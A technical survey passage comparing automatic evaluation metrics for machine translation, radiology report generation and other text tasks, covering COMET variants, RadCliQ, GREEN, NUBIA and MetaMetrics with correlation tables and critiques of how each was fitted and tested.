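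The third version works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. An algorithm finds the smallest set of edits that turns the candidate into the reference. Tokens that can stay get the tag OK, and those that would have to change get the tag BAD. If the reference is "the train leaves at nine" and the candidate is "the train leaves at five", only "five" is BAD. COMET learns an embedding for each tag, adds it to the token's embedding, and includes the result in the pooling step. A correct synonym also gets the tag BAD, so the network has to learn from ratings which mismatches are serious.

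For comparison, COMET was retrained on data in which 40% of the examples contained artificial errors in names and numbers. This version receives no scores or tags from other metrics.

All the COMET versions were trained on the same basic data, 950,069 direct assessments in 32 language pairs from WMT campaigns between 2017 and 2020. The development and test sets used a different kind of rating, MQM scores. The development scores came from 2021, and the test scores came from 2022 and covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, each with conversations, e-commerce texts, news and social media posts.

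### Small gains on ratings, larger ones on planted errors

Glushkova and colleagues also used two challenge sets, collections of examples built to expose particular failures. DEMETR has 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages. Each contains a Google Translate output, a copy of it with one planted error, and a human reference translation. The planted errors are of 35 kinds. ACES has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of problem, some of which depend on context or knowledge of the world. On both sets, tau compares only the better and the worse translation in each example.

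| Evaluator | 2022 MQM ratings | DEMETR | ACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.150 | 0.570 | −0.153 |
| chrF | 0.176 | 0.743 | 0.127 |
| COMET | 0.321 | 0.875 | 0.196 |
| Ensemble | 0.317 | 0.903 | 0.238 |
| COMET + BLEU and chrF features | 0.323 | 0.912 | 0.164 |
| COMET + word tags | 0.334 | 0.924 | 0.198 |
| COMET + artificial errors | 0.322 | 0.873 | 0.263 |

The BLEU and chrF scores made almost no difference on the MQM ratings. The ensemble did slightly worse than COMET alone. Its weights came from the 2021 ratings, where a little BLEU and chrF evidently helped, but the benefit did not carry over to 2022. Only the word tags brought a clear gain, most consistently for Chinese to English, where tau rose in all four text types. The version trained on artificial errors had the highest Pearson's r (0.411), compared with 0.405 for the word tags and 0.393 for plain COMET.

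On DEMETR, plain COMET preferred the damaged translation in 6.3% of the pairs. This error rate was 4.9% for the ensemble, 4.4% with metric features and 3.8% with word tags, so the tags removed about two fifths of COMET's mistakes. BLEU alone was wrong in 21% of the pairs and chrF in 13%, but they improved COMET because they were often right where it was wrong. Metric features had the lowest error rate on critical errors, 3.1% against COMET's 4.2%, while word tags did best on minor errors, reducing the rate from 7.8% to 3.6%.

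However, DEMETR's design favours overlap metrics. The two translations in a pair are identical except for one change, so if the changed word was also in the reference, the damaged copy loses a match that the original keeps. Two independent translations of a sentence also differ in many harmless ways, which affect BLEU and chrF as much as errors do.

On ACES, the metric features lowered the average from 0.196 to 0.164. The results by category show why. For overtranslation, where the candidate is more specific than the source, BLEU has a tau of −0.84, meaning it scores the wrong translation higher in about 92% of the pairs. The wrong translation evidently shares more words with the reference than the right one does. Adding BLEU and chrF as features lowered COMET's tau in this category from 0.27 to 0.09, and for undertranslation, the opposite error, from 0.08 to −0.18. For added content, which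 BLEU detects well, the features raised COMET's tau from 0.35 to 0.44.

The ensemble's results differed from those of the features. It raised COMET's tau from 0.70 to 0.83 for omissions and from 0.71 to 0.89 for untranslated text, and its average was higher than COMET's. But the two were nearly equal (9.81 and 9.83) on ACES's official total, which counts major errors five times as heavily as minor ones. Training on artificial errors gave the highest total, 11.70, followed by the word tags with 10.34. Glushkova and colleagues suggest combining these two methods but did not test the combination.

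### Why correlation alone is a poor guide to features

Adding BLEU and chrF to COMET, whether in an ensemble or as features, reduces its failures on DEMETR by between a fifth and a third. Someone choosing among these versions by tau on the MQM ratings would miss this improvement, because they would reject the ensemble and see no reason to compute the two scores as features.

A rare error can hardly affect a correlation. Suppose that one translation in a hundred contains a wrong number that COMET overlooks. About 2% of all pairs then include such a translation. If a new feature corrects the order in a tenth of those pairs, it corrects 0.2% of all pairs, and tau rises by 0.004, because each corrected pair changes from −1 to +1. This gain is no larger than the difference between COMET and the ensemble, and noise in the ratings could easily hide it. Yet the feature might be the most valuable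 part of the evaluator for a hospital that translates dosage instructions.

Choosing by DEMETR alone would also be a mistake, since it would favour the metric features that did badly on ACES. Both sets contain errors planted in proportions their designers chose, so neither shows how often those errors occur in a current system's output. Of the versions with added information from BLEU, chrF or word matching, only the one with word tags did at least as well as COMET on all three tests. A careful choice would combine ordinary ratings with examples of the errors that matter most in the intended use, weighted by how often they occur there.

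### Current translation metrics

MetricX-25 scores translations from text alone, without using BLEU or chrF scores. Juraska and colleagues built it from Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. They turned the model into an encoder, averaged its token vectors and added a layer that outputs a score. The input contains the source, the candidate, the reference if there is one, the language names, and a label specifying either an MQM score or an Error Span Annotation score. With the label, one model can predict both kinds of score without losing accuracy on either.

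Like the artificial-error version of COMET, MetricX is also trained on synthetic examples to reduce its blind spots. These are bad translations of kinds that are rare in the WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, over- and undertranslation, and missing punctuation. On the 2024 MQM data, MetricX-25 ordered pairs of single translations correctly more often than its predecessor, by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points depending on the language pair. The results for whole systems were mixed.

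Regression over other evaluators' scores is still used in ensembles. In *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025) fitted six standard kinds of regression to the scores of fine-tuned encoders and language models. The best single evaluators on the two test sets had taus of 0.279 and 0.324. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.294 and 0.356 with three features, and 0.293 and 0.346 with all 23. The other 20 features therefore contributed nothing, like most of Blend's 57 metrics. The encoders had been trained on some of the same rated texts as the regression, so their scores on those texts were probably more accurate than on new ones, and the regression may have given them too much weight. MetaMetrics also learns weights for existing metrics, but it covers many tasks besides translation.

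These evaluators work without a reference, so none of the 23 features is a BLEU or chrF score. Hrabal and colleagues instead used chrF as a training target, as BLEURT did with BLEU. They first trained their encoders to predict chrF on machine translations that people had corrected, in 226 language pairs, and then trained them on MQM scores.

By 2026, many of the leading evaluators were LLM judges, large language models that follow a prompt and need no ratings for training. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results from that year's WMT evaluation task, averaged over eight language pairs. The segment-level column gives Dilanni and Deutsch's correlation of score differences. The system-level column shows how well the evaluator's comparisons between systems match the raters'.

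| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| bytepop_pro10 | ensemble | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |

chrF, a formula from 2015, almost matched COMET-22 on single segments and was ahead of it on systems. It clearly still carries information, but researchers now tend to report it beside neural metrics instead of feeding it into them. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses chrF, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and an LLM judge as separate measures. The Gemini judge reads only the source and the candidate, and without a reference there is no BLEU or chrF score to add.

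In two entries from 2026, prompting has taken the place of feature selection. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts an OpenAI model for a score, without asking it to list errors or give reasons. The paper compares prompts mainly by how well the scores separate error-free translations from flawed ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) prompts one model three times, for accuracy, fluency and consistency, and adds up the severities of the errors the model reports. Only the consistency prompt covers the whole document, so it can reveal when a translation gives one person or place two different names.

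Kim and colleagues then removed the consistency prompt to measure its effect. This changed 10.1% of the scores but not the overall ranking of systems. A system-level comparison based on that ranking would not show the prompt's contribution, even though the prompt detects inconsistent names that the other two cannot.

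## RadCliQ, a combined score for radiology reports fitted to radiologists' error counts

RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality) is a combined metric for judging chest X-ray reports that AI systems write from the image. It compares the AI's report with the one a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray and predicts how many errors radiologists would find in the AI's version. Like Blend and S3, it is a regression on the scores of existing metrics.

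A report usually has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and a short impression, which gives the conclusions. RadCliQ was fitted only to impressions.

### The four inputs

Two of the inputs are general-purpose metrics, BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU is computed from single words and word pairs, and BERTScore is computed with a small language model that has no medical training. Both can miss a dropped "no" before "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung).

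The third input comes from CheXbert, a BERT model that labels reports for 14 observations (13 common conditions and "no finding"). CheXbert turns each report into a vector, and the metric is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) defines the metric with the model's embeddings, but some later papers, such as *FineRadScore* (2024), describe a comparison of the 14 labels. The labels don't record where a finding is, and embeddings from a model trained to predict them may not represent location well either.

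RadGraph F1, the fourth input, was new when RadCliQ came out. The RadGraph model extracts entities (findings and parts of the body) and the relations between them from both reports. Two entities match if they have the same words and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and both of their entities match. The metric is the average of two F1 scores, one for entities and one for relations, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

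Suppose the reference is "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) and the candidate is "small right pleural effusion". If RadGraph extracts each word as an entity, three of the four entities match, for an F1 of 0.75. If it links "small" to "effusion", "effusion" to "pleural" and "left" or "right" to "pleural", two of the three relations match, for an F1 of 0.67. The average of the two scores is 0.71, even though the candidate puts the fluid on the wrong side.

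RadGraph also makes extraction errors. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts RadGraph's accuracy at an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 and concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1. That conclusion can only hold for reports that word the findings differently from the reference, because RadGraph makes the same mistakes on an exact copy. Current systems mostly score between 0.15 and 0.49.

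### Two versions of the formula

Papers disagree about what goes into RadCliQ. *Libra* (2024) and *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023) describe a regression on BLEU and RadGraph F1, while *FineRadScore* and *VividMed* (2024) list all four metrics. Each description fits one version. The original formula, from August 2022, has two features:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559·b − 0.526·g

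Here b and g are the standardized BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores. Standardized features average zero, so the intercept, 1.642, is the average number of errors in the rated reports. A candidate one standard deviation above the mean on both metrics has 0.56 predicted errors, and a candidate one standard deviation below on both has 2.73. At two standard deviations above, the prediction is −0.53, because a linear formula can give values below zero.

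The developers chose BLEU and RadGraph F1 because both metrics scored all five of the existing report-writing systems they tested above a baseline that picks a random report from the training data. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not. The developers did not base the choice on how well the metrics correlated with the ratings.

In May 2023, the developers' code, rajpurkarlab's *CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), switched to a new version of the score, RadCliQ-v1. According to the documentation of rajpurkarlab's *ReXrank Evaluation Metrics*, v1 is a linear regression on all four metrics and does not standardize them separately. Omitting standardization does not change the predictions of an ordinary least-squares fit, because the weights adjust to offset any rescaling.

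The code keeps the older version as v0, but v0 may not be the 2022 formula. According to the documentation, v0 scales its inputs by their minimum and maximum, and the five example scores printed there do not fit any weighted sum of BLEU and RadGraph F1 alone. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), one of whom is also an author of RadCliQ, mention BERTScore and CheXbert similarity among the inputs to both versions. A paper that reports "RadCliQ" should therefore name the version and the code.

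### The 200 rated pairs

The ratings behind RadCliQ are public as the ReXVal dataset. Yu and colleagues drew 50 cases at random from the test part of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from one hospital in Boston. For each case, they used each of the four metrics to search the roughly 185,000 training cases for the impression closest to the reference. This gave four candidates per case and 200 candidate-reference pairs in all. Every candidate was therefore an impression that a radiologist had written about another X-ray.

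Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in each candidate and marked them as clinically significant or insignificant. They used six categories:

- a false finding;
- an omitted finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
- a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the reference does not mention;
- an omitted change since an earlier X-ray.

The radiologists did not know which metric had selected a candidate, but all six were co-investigators of the study.

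The counts show that the metrics miss different kinds of errors, which is why combining them might help. Candidates selected by BLEU had 0.81 false findings on average, against 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. But candidates selected by CheXbert similarity had 0.23 wrong locations on average, against 0.11 for BLEU.

The radiologists often disagreed. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared their counts of significant errors and found that two radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 per report, with pairs ranging from 0.50 to 1.37. These differences are large, given that the average report had only 1.64 errors of both kinds. For agreement in ranking, the same paper gives a tau of 0.41 to 0.60 in one passage, 0.48 to 0.64 in another and 0.81 in a table, without explaining the discrepancy.

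### Correlation with the error counts

The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and the radiologists' average error count, signed so that higher is better. The first two columns are the developers' figures from 2022, and the last is from Ostmeier and colleagues.

| Metric | All errors, 2022 | Significant errors, 2022 | All errors, *GREEN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.35 |
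| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 | – |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.49 |
| RadCliQ | 0.522 (first version) | – | 0.61 (v1) |

The two sets of figures differ partly because they come from different implementations. *GREEN* also gives inconsistent values for RadGraph F1, 0.57 in its table and 0.47 in its text.

The first version of RadCliQ beat BERTScore by 0.022 on the same 200 pairs that the developers used to fit its weights. They held out no ratings and used no cross-validation. Overfitting is probably slight because the formula has only three fitted numbers. It explains 42.3% of the variance in error counts, or 41.7% after the standard correction for the number of features. But a lead of 0.022 is small enough that even a slight upward bias could matter. The 2022 confidence interval for RadCliQ, 0.520 to 0.525, is implausibly narrow for a sample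 of 50 cases. Ostmeier and colleagues report an interval of 0.55 to 0.66 for v1, but they also used ReXVal, the dataset that the developers used to build RadCliQ, so their result isn't an independent test.

A larger problem is that the candidate reports in ReXVal are much closer to the references than real systems' reports are. The developers wanted close candidates so that radiologists could pinpoint individual errors. Across the MIMIC-CXR test set, impressions retrieved with BLEU had an average BLEU of 0.566, while the best system the developers tested reached 0.087. The corresponding figures for RadGraph F1 were 0.677 and 0.110. When RadCliQ scores a real system, it is therefore often extrapolating from much better candidates, and Yu and colleagues warn that ReXVal may not represent reports that differ greatly from the reference.

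Agreement on this set can be misleading. BERTScore was the best single metric on the 200 pairs, yet it ranked at least one real system below randomly chosen reports. The set provides reasonable evidence that RadCliQ can order near-matches among one hospital's impressions, but little evidence about how it performs on findings sections, other hospitals or machine-written text.

### Six hospitals

ReXamine-Global tests whether metrics for radiology reports still work when writing styles differ between hospitals. Banerjee and colleagues applied it in five steps to seven metrics, including both versions of RadCliQ.

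1. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, the American ones were long and divided into subsections, and the German ones had been machine-translated into English.
2. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR with instructions to keep the content. A clinical expert checked ten of the results.
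3. GPT-4 then changed a few lines of the rewritten report, for instance by denying a condition that was present. The altered report was the candidate.
4. Each metric scored the candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten one.
5. A specialist in internal medicine and a radiology resident counted the errors, with 120 reports each and a few more to check their agreement.

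Since the two references have the same content, a metric unaffected by style would give the candidate the same score both times. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the scores differed using a paired t-test at each hospital. The statistic is t = d̄ / (s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference between the two scores, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 40. Values of t beyond about ±2 normally count as significant.

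For RadCliQ-v1, t averaged −22.2 over the six hospitals and ranged from −32.4 to −12.8. Negative values mean that the candidate scored better against the reference in its own style. The typical shift was about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the shifts, so the effect was extremely consistent, but t does not measure its size in predicted errors. The average for v0 was −20.5. Among the inputs, BERTScore (−29.7) and BLEU (−27.2) were the most sensitive to style, followed by RadGraph F1 (−13.7) and CheXbert similarity (−6.3). A system tested at a new hospital could therefore get a worse RadCliQ score even if it made no more errors there.

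The only metric that showed no significant effect of style was a version of *FineRadScore*, an LLM judge in which GPT-4 checks each line of the report and counts those that need correction.

The next table shows how well the scores ranked each hospital's candidates, as Spearman correlations with the experts' error counts. Positive values are good.

| Hospital | RadCliQ-v1, original reference | RadCliQ-v1, rewritten reference | CheXbert similarity, original | *FineRadScore*, original |
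|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Lebanon | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
| Taiwan | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| United States | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Germany | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

With 40 reports, a correlation within about 0.31 of zero could easily be chance, so RadCliQ-v1 showed no clear agreement with the experts at any hospital, in either style. With the original references, its average correlation was −0.02, below the 0.12 of CheXbert similarity, one of its inputs. BLEU's correlation was negative at all six hospitals. Report length may be part of the reason. The experts counted errors, while overlap metrics measure the share of the text that matches. GPT-4 left most lines unchanged, so several errors in a long report affect only a small share of its text.

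This test was hard for RadCliQ and in some ways unfair. The experts found 667 errors in 240 candidates, or 2.8 per report, and since GPT-4 had been told to change only a few lines in each, there was probably little variation to rank. Only two physicians counted the errors. *FineRadScore* had the advantage of producing a count itself, and it used GPT-4, the same model that had inserted the errors. Domain shift is a problem for trained translation metrics too, but here changing the style while keeping the content constant was enough to change the score.

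### GREEN and the objection to a single number

Ostmeier and colleagues criticise RadCliQ as hard to interpret, because the weights of its components are "unknown" and one number is not enough for clinical use. Their alternative, GREEN, is a language model with seven billion parameters that lists the errors in a candidate, explains each one and counts the findings that match the reference. Its score is

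GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or zero if nothing matches. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8. Ostmeier and colleagues trained the model on GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of reports and used radiologists' ratings only to test it.

The complaint about weights is mistaken. The developers published those of the first version, and the file that contains v1's weights comes with the code. Since the formula is linear, anyone can split a difference between two reports into its parts. Under the 2022 formula, if one candidate's BLEU is a standard deviation lower than another's and their RadGraph F1 is equal, the whole difference of 0.56 predicted errors comes from wording. (*GREEN* also lists ROUGE among RadCliQ's inputs and leaves out BERTScore, which fits neither version.)

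The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because no breakdown of RadCliQ can show a radiologist that the effusion is on the wrong side. *FineRadScore* makes the same point about composite scores. How much this matters depends on the use. A developer who wants to rank ten systems on thousands of reports needs one number per system, which the GREEN score also provides. Someone who wants to repair a system or check a single report needs a list of errors. Producing the list takes 3.75 seconds per report on a data-centre GPU when reports are processed singly, compared with about 0.015 seconds for ROUGE.

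On the ReXVal ratings, the GREEN score was barely ahead of RadCliQ-v1, with a tau of 0.63 against 0.61 and overlapping confidence intervals. A plain count of the errors GREEN finds did much better, at 0.79. The radiologists also counted errors, so this comparison favours a count over a proportion such as the GREEN score. Ostmeier and colleagues caution that new scores may overfit to the design of this benchmark.

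### Reports from real systems

*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a newer test on machine-written reports. Radiologists marked errors in 624 candidates from three systems, with three candidates for each of 208 reference texts. The references came from three collections and included 148 findings sections. The table shows tau with the number of significant errors, computed over all candidates together. A negative tau is good here, because a better score should go with fewer errors.

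| Metric | Tau |
|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 |
| RadCliQ | −0.107 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.011 |
| BLEU | 0.034 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.074 |

This is the best evidence for the combination. On ratings not used to fit it, RadCliQ did better than all four of its inputs. Three of those inputs had no clear relation to the errors, and the fourth correlated with them in the wrong direction. But RadCliQ's tau of −0.107 is weak. GREEN also did much worse than on ReXVal, so the new ratings must be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to RadCliQ. One reason may be that errors were rare. The set has a little over 450 significant error labels, or about 0.7 per candidate, so many candidates are tied.

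The ranking changed when Xu and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray. GREEN (−0.195), BERTScore (−0.160) and BLEU (−0.153) ranked highest, so BERTScore and BLEU, which are both inputs to RadCliQ, were better than the combined score at choosing between reports on one patient. RadCliQ's best result, −0.350, was on significant errors of grammar and readability, a category that ReXVal did not include.

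### Leaderboards and recent papers

RadCliQ remains in wide use. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for systems that write chest X-ray reports, includes it among eight metrics, and its code uses RadCliQ for the main ranking. The code averages RadCliQ-v1 over all reports and takes the reciprocal, so that higher is better. In an example with six systems from 2025, two from Microsoft Research lead with 1.233 and 1.217, which correspond to mean RadCliQ scores of 0.811 and 0.822. Ranking the same six by GREEN would move the third, Stanford's CheXOne-R1, to fifth.

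The inverse also enlarges differences near the top of the leaderboard. An improvement from 1.3 to 1.2 in RadCliQ adds 0.06 to the leaderboard score, but one from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 0.18. As the average approaches zero, which a linear regression allows, the leaderboard score grows without limit.

A 2026 review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, still describes RadCliQ as the metric closest to radiologists' judgment. But Xu and colleagues report newer ratings that favour GREEN, and they call composite scores like RadCliQ difficult to replicate. For example, *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes RadCliQ with RadGraph-XL, a later extraction model. RadCliQ's developers fitted its weights to scores from the original RadGraph, so the paper's results are not strictly comparable with those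 on the leaderboard unless the weights are refitted.

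## MetaMetrics, one fitting method for many tasks

Blend, S3 and RadCliQ each score one kind of text, while NUBIA and MetaMetrics each cover several. NUBIA's developers fitted an evaluator to ratings of translations and then applied it unchanged to image captions. MetaMetrics is a method for combining metrics, and its developers fitted a new combination for every task, from summaries to chatbot answers.

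### NUBIA, from translations to captions

*NUBIA* (Kane, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2020) describes an evaluator with up to eight features, six of which come from pretrained language models. One model estimates how similar the candidate and the reference are in meaning. A second gives the probabilities that the two texts agree, that they contradict each other, and that neither holds. GPT-2, which predicts the next word, supplies the perplexity of each text, which measures how unexpected its words are and tends to be high for ungrammatical sentences. The last two features are the number of words in each text.

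A small network with ten hidden nodes turns these eight numbers into a score. Its 101 weights are the only part of NUBIA that Kane and colleagues fitted to ratings of translations. They trained the similarity model separately, on 8,628 sentence pairs that people had scored from 0 to 5 for closeness in meaning. For the 2017 WMT test, they used the same 5,360 rated translations as BLEURT. NUBIA's Pearson correlation was 0.777, compared with 0.768 for BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT. The similarity feature alone reached 0.723.

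They then refitted the network on 9,280 translations from 2015 to 2017 and used that version for the 2018 and 2019 translation tests and for captions from Flickr8k, a set of photographs with five reference captions each. Three experts had rated 5,822 pairs of images and candidate captions from 1 to 4. NUBIA's tau with their average rating was 0.495, although it had not been trained on caption ratings. SPICE, a metric designed for captions, reached 0.45, BLEURT 0.434 and BERTScore 0.394.

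BLEURT did better than NUBIA on the 2017 translations but worse on captions. Training on translation ratings changed BLEURT's whole language model but only about a hundred parameters in NUBIA, so NUBIA may have become less specialized for translation, though one comparison is not enough to establish this. The caption test also suited NUBIA because the candidate captions were picked from the whole dataset and could describe a different picture. Detecting those mismatches requires little more than comparing meaning, which NUBIA's strongest feature does.

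Kane and colleagues did not test summaries because, they said, no collection of rated summaries existed. But the TAC ratings used to build S3 were already more than ten years old.

### How MetaMetrics combines scores

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pool of metrics commonly used for the task. For summaries, the pool includes ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT. For captions, it includes CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image. For chatbot answers, it consists of reward models, the learned evaluators that developers use to train chatbots. The features are always scores rather than the coordinates of an embedding.

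Metrics have different scales, so MetaMetrics first converts each score y to a common one. It moves values outside the metric's official range to the nearest end, then computes (y − min) / (max − min), which lies between 0 and 1. If a low score means good quality, as with error counts, it subtracts the result from 1.

Winata and colleagues combine the scaled scores in two ways. The first is a weighted sum, with each weight between 0 and 1, chosen to give the highest correlation (usually Kendall's tau) with the human ratings. The second is XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting whose decision trees can represent interactions, such as word overlap mattering only when two texts are already close in meaning. For most tasks, the trees minimize the error of the predicted ratings, and correlation is used to choose which metrics to keep. The method repeatedly drops the least important metric and compares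 the correlations of the resulting versions by cross-validation.

### One fit, step by step

Kendall's tau changes only when two candidates swap places, so it has no useful slope to show which way to move the weights. It is also slow to compute over a large dataset. Bayesian optimisation can search for good weights with few trials. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) used it to fit the translation version to MQM scores for about 150,000 translations from the 2020 to 2022 WMT campaigns.

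1. They computed nine metric scores for every translation and scaled them. The pool contained three sizes of MetricX-23 (an ancestor of MetricX-25), two versions of BERTScore, and one each of YiSi-1, BLEURT, COMET and XCOMET-XL, a larger relative of COMET.
2. They tried five starting sets of nine weights. For each set they added up the weighted scores of every translation and measured tau between the totals and the human scores.
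3. They fitted a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts tau for any untried set of weights and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. A selection rule picked the next set to try. Such rules favour sets for which the predicted tau is high or very uncertain. A common one maximizes μ + κσ, where μ is the prediction, σ its uncertainty and κ a constant that controls how adventurous the search is.
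5. They measured the actual tau for that set, added it to the data and updated the Gaussian process. The search ran for 100 such steps.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar weights give similar results. Its kernel, a function that measures this similarity, was of the Matérn type:

k(w, w′) = (1 + √5·d/l + 5d²/(3l²)) · exp(−√5·d/l)

Here d is the distance between the weight sets w and w′, and l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel is 1 for identical sets and about 0.52 at a distance of l. A trial therefore gives the search much information about nearby weights and almost none about distant ones.

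Six of the nine weights ended at zero, which left

score = 1.0000 · MetricX-23-XXL + 0.2733 · XCOMET-XL + 0.2055 · COMET

Suppose translation A has a MetricX score of 5 on its scale from 0 (perfect) to 25, an XCOMET-XL score of 0.90 and a COMET score of 0.85. The scaled MetricX score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.80, and the total is 0.80 + 0.246 + 0.175 = 1.22. Translation B has scores of 4, 0.70 and 0.80, which give 0.84 + 0.191 + 0.164 = 1.20. B has the better MetricX score, but A has the higher total because it scores higher on the other two metrics.

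A metric's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how widely its scores vary. If most translations have MetricX scores between 0 and 5, their scaled scores lie between 0.8 and 1, so MetricX can change the total by only 0.2. If XCOMET-XL scores for the same translations range from 0.5 to 1, XCOMET-XL can change the total by 0.14 despite its much smaller weight.

In the 2024 WMT competition, MetaMetrics had an average agreement with raters of 0.725 across the system and segment levels, just ahead of the newer MetricX-24 at 0.721. Its advantage came from the segment level (0.596 against 0.586). Without references, MetricX-24 did better, with an average of 0.714 against 0.684. Anugraha and colleagues also tried separate weights for each language pair. This left segment-level accuracy unchanged at 0.542 for English to German, the only one of the three test pairs with ratings in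 the fitting data.

### Results by task

The table compares each fit with the strongest single metric. The figures are tau for summaries, question answering and captions, and an average of several correlations for translation. For chatbot answers, the figure is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer marked as better. The last column counts the metrics that the search weighted above zero. A range in that column means that Winata and colleagues fitted a separate sum for each of four qualities.

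| Ratings | Examples for fitting | Best single metric | Weighted sum | Boosted trees | Metrics in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, without G-Eval and UniEval | 510 | 0.140 (BLEURT) | 0.174 | 0.210 | 5–7 |
| Summaries, with both | 510 | 0.422 (G-Eval) | 0.433 | 0.424 | 1–8 |
| Translations, 2023 | 150,343 | 0.817 (XCOMET-XL) | 0.819 | 0.825 | 3 |
| Answers to questions | 7,675 | 0.494 (METEOR) | 0.512 | 0.536 | 7 |
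| Captions, Flickr8k | 1,746 | 0.603 (SPICE) | 0.664 | 0.670 | 8 |
| Captions, THumB | 600 | 0.292 (CLIPScore) | 0.329 | 0.277 | 7 |
| Chatbot answers | 125,148 | 94.1% (Nemotron 70B) | 93.5% | 92.9% | 6 |

The summary ratings come from *SummEval*. G-Eval is an LLM judge that uses GPT-4, and UniEval is another evaluator based on a language model. Without these two, the best combination of 14 older scores reached a tau of 0.210, half of what G-Eval achieves alone. Adding the older scores to G-Eval and UniEval lowered the boosted trees' tau from 0.447 to 0.424. The trees learned from 510 summaries, and most of the extra features probably gave them more chances to fit noise. For fluency, the weighted sum consisted of G-Eval alone.

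For chatbot answers, the weighted sum combined six reward models with at most eight billion parameters each. It scored higher than the best of the six (92.9%) but lower than Nemotron, which has 70 billion parameters.

The translation result is weaker than Winata and colleagues suggest. They write that MetaMetrics outperforms all baselines, including ensembles, but in their table a simple weighted average scores 0.827, higher than both MetaMetrics fits. Equal weights score 0.824, while the weights from the search score 0.819. The search optimized tau on single segments and the overall score also covers whole systems, but that difference doesn't explain the gap. On the measure closest to tau, the share of segment pairs ranked correctly, the searched weights and equal weights both average 0.580 over the three language pairs.

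A likelier cause is overlap between the ratings, the same weakness as in Hrabal and colleagues' regression. According to Anugraha and colleagues, MetricX-23 was trained on MQM scores from 2020 and 2021, two of the three years used to fit the weights, so the search may have given it too much weight. On the 2023 ratings, MetricX-23-XXL alone reached 0.808, lower than XCOMET-XL.

With a small fitting set, MetaMetrics could also keep irrelevant metrics and do worse than a single metric, as separate results for the four collections of answers in the table's combined figure show. With 4,528 rated answers from Natural Questions, the search kept four metrics, and the boosted trees reached 0.543, against 0.517 for METEOR. With 90 answers from SemEval, a test of everyday reasoning about short texts, the search kept 12. Five of them were a reward model's scores for qualities of computer code, such as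 readability and style, which can hardly matter for these answers. The weighted sum reached 0.464 and the trees 0.486, both below plain ROUGE at 0.521. The search had only 40 steps to set more than 20 weights, so some of the 12 may remain only because it did not finish. *AutoMetrics*, a regression over retrieved and generated metrics, uses MetaMetrics as a baseline on small new tasks of this kind.

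### Refitting a method and transferring an evaluator

These experiments mainly test whether the method can be refitted to different tasks. Each row of the table has its own ratings, pool of metrics and weights, and at least one of the two fits beats the best single metric in every row except the last. This supports using MetaMetrics on a new task for which someone has collected ratings. Winata and colleagues never test whether weights fitted to one task work on another. In most cases they could not, because the inputs differ. For example, a caption evaluator that relies on CLIPScore needs an image, which a translation doesn't have.

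Weights fitted to predict one quality may not even work for another quality of the same texts. On a second set of summaries, called BenchmarkLLM, the search chose chrF and two versions of SummaQA to predict faithfulness to the article. SummaQA checks whether a program can answer questions about the article from the summary. To predict coherence, the search chose BARTScore, BERTScore, BLEURT and two versions of ROUGE, so the two sums have no metric in common. One version of SummaQA has a tau of 0.330 with faithfulness and −0.003 with coherence.

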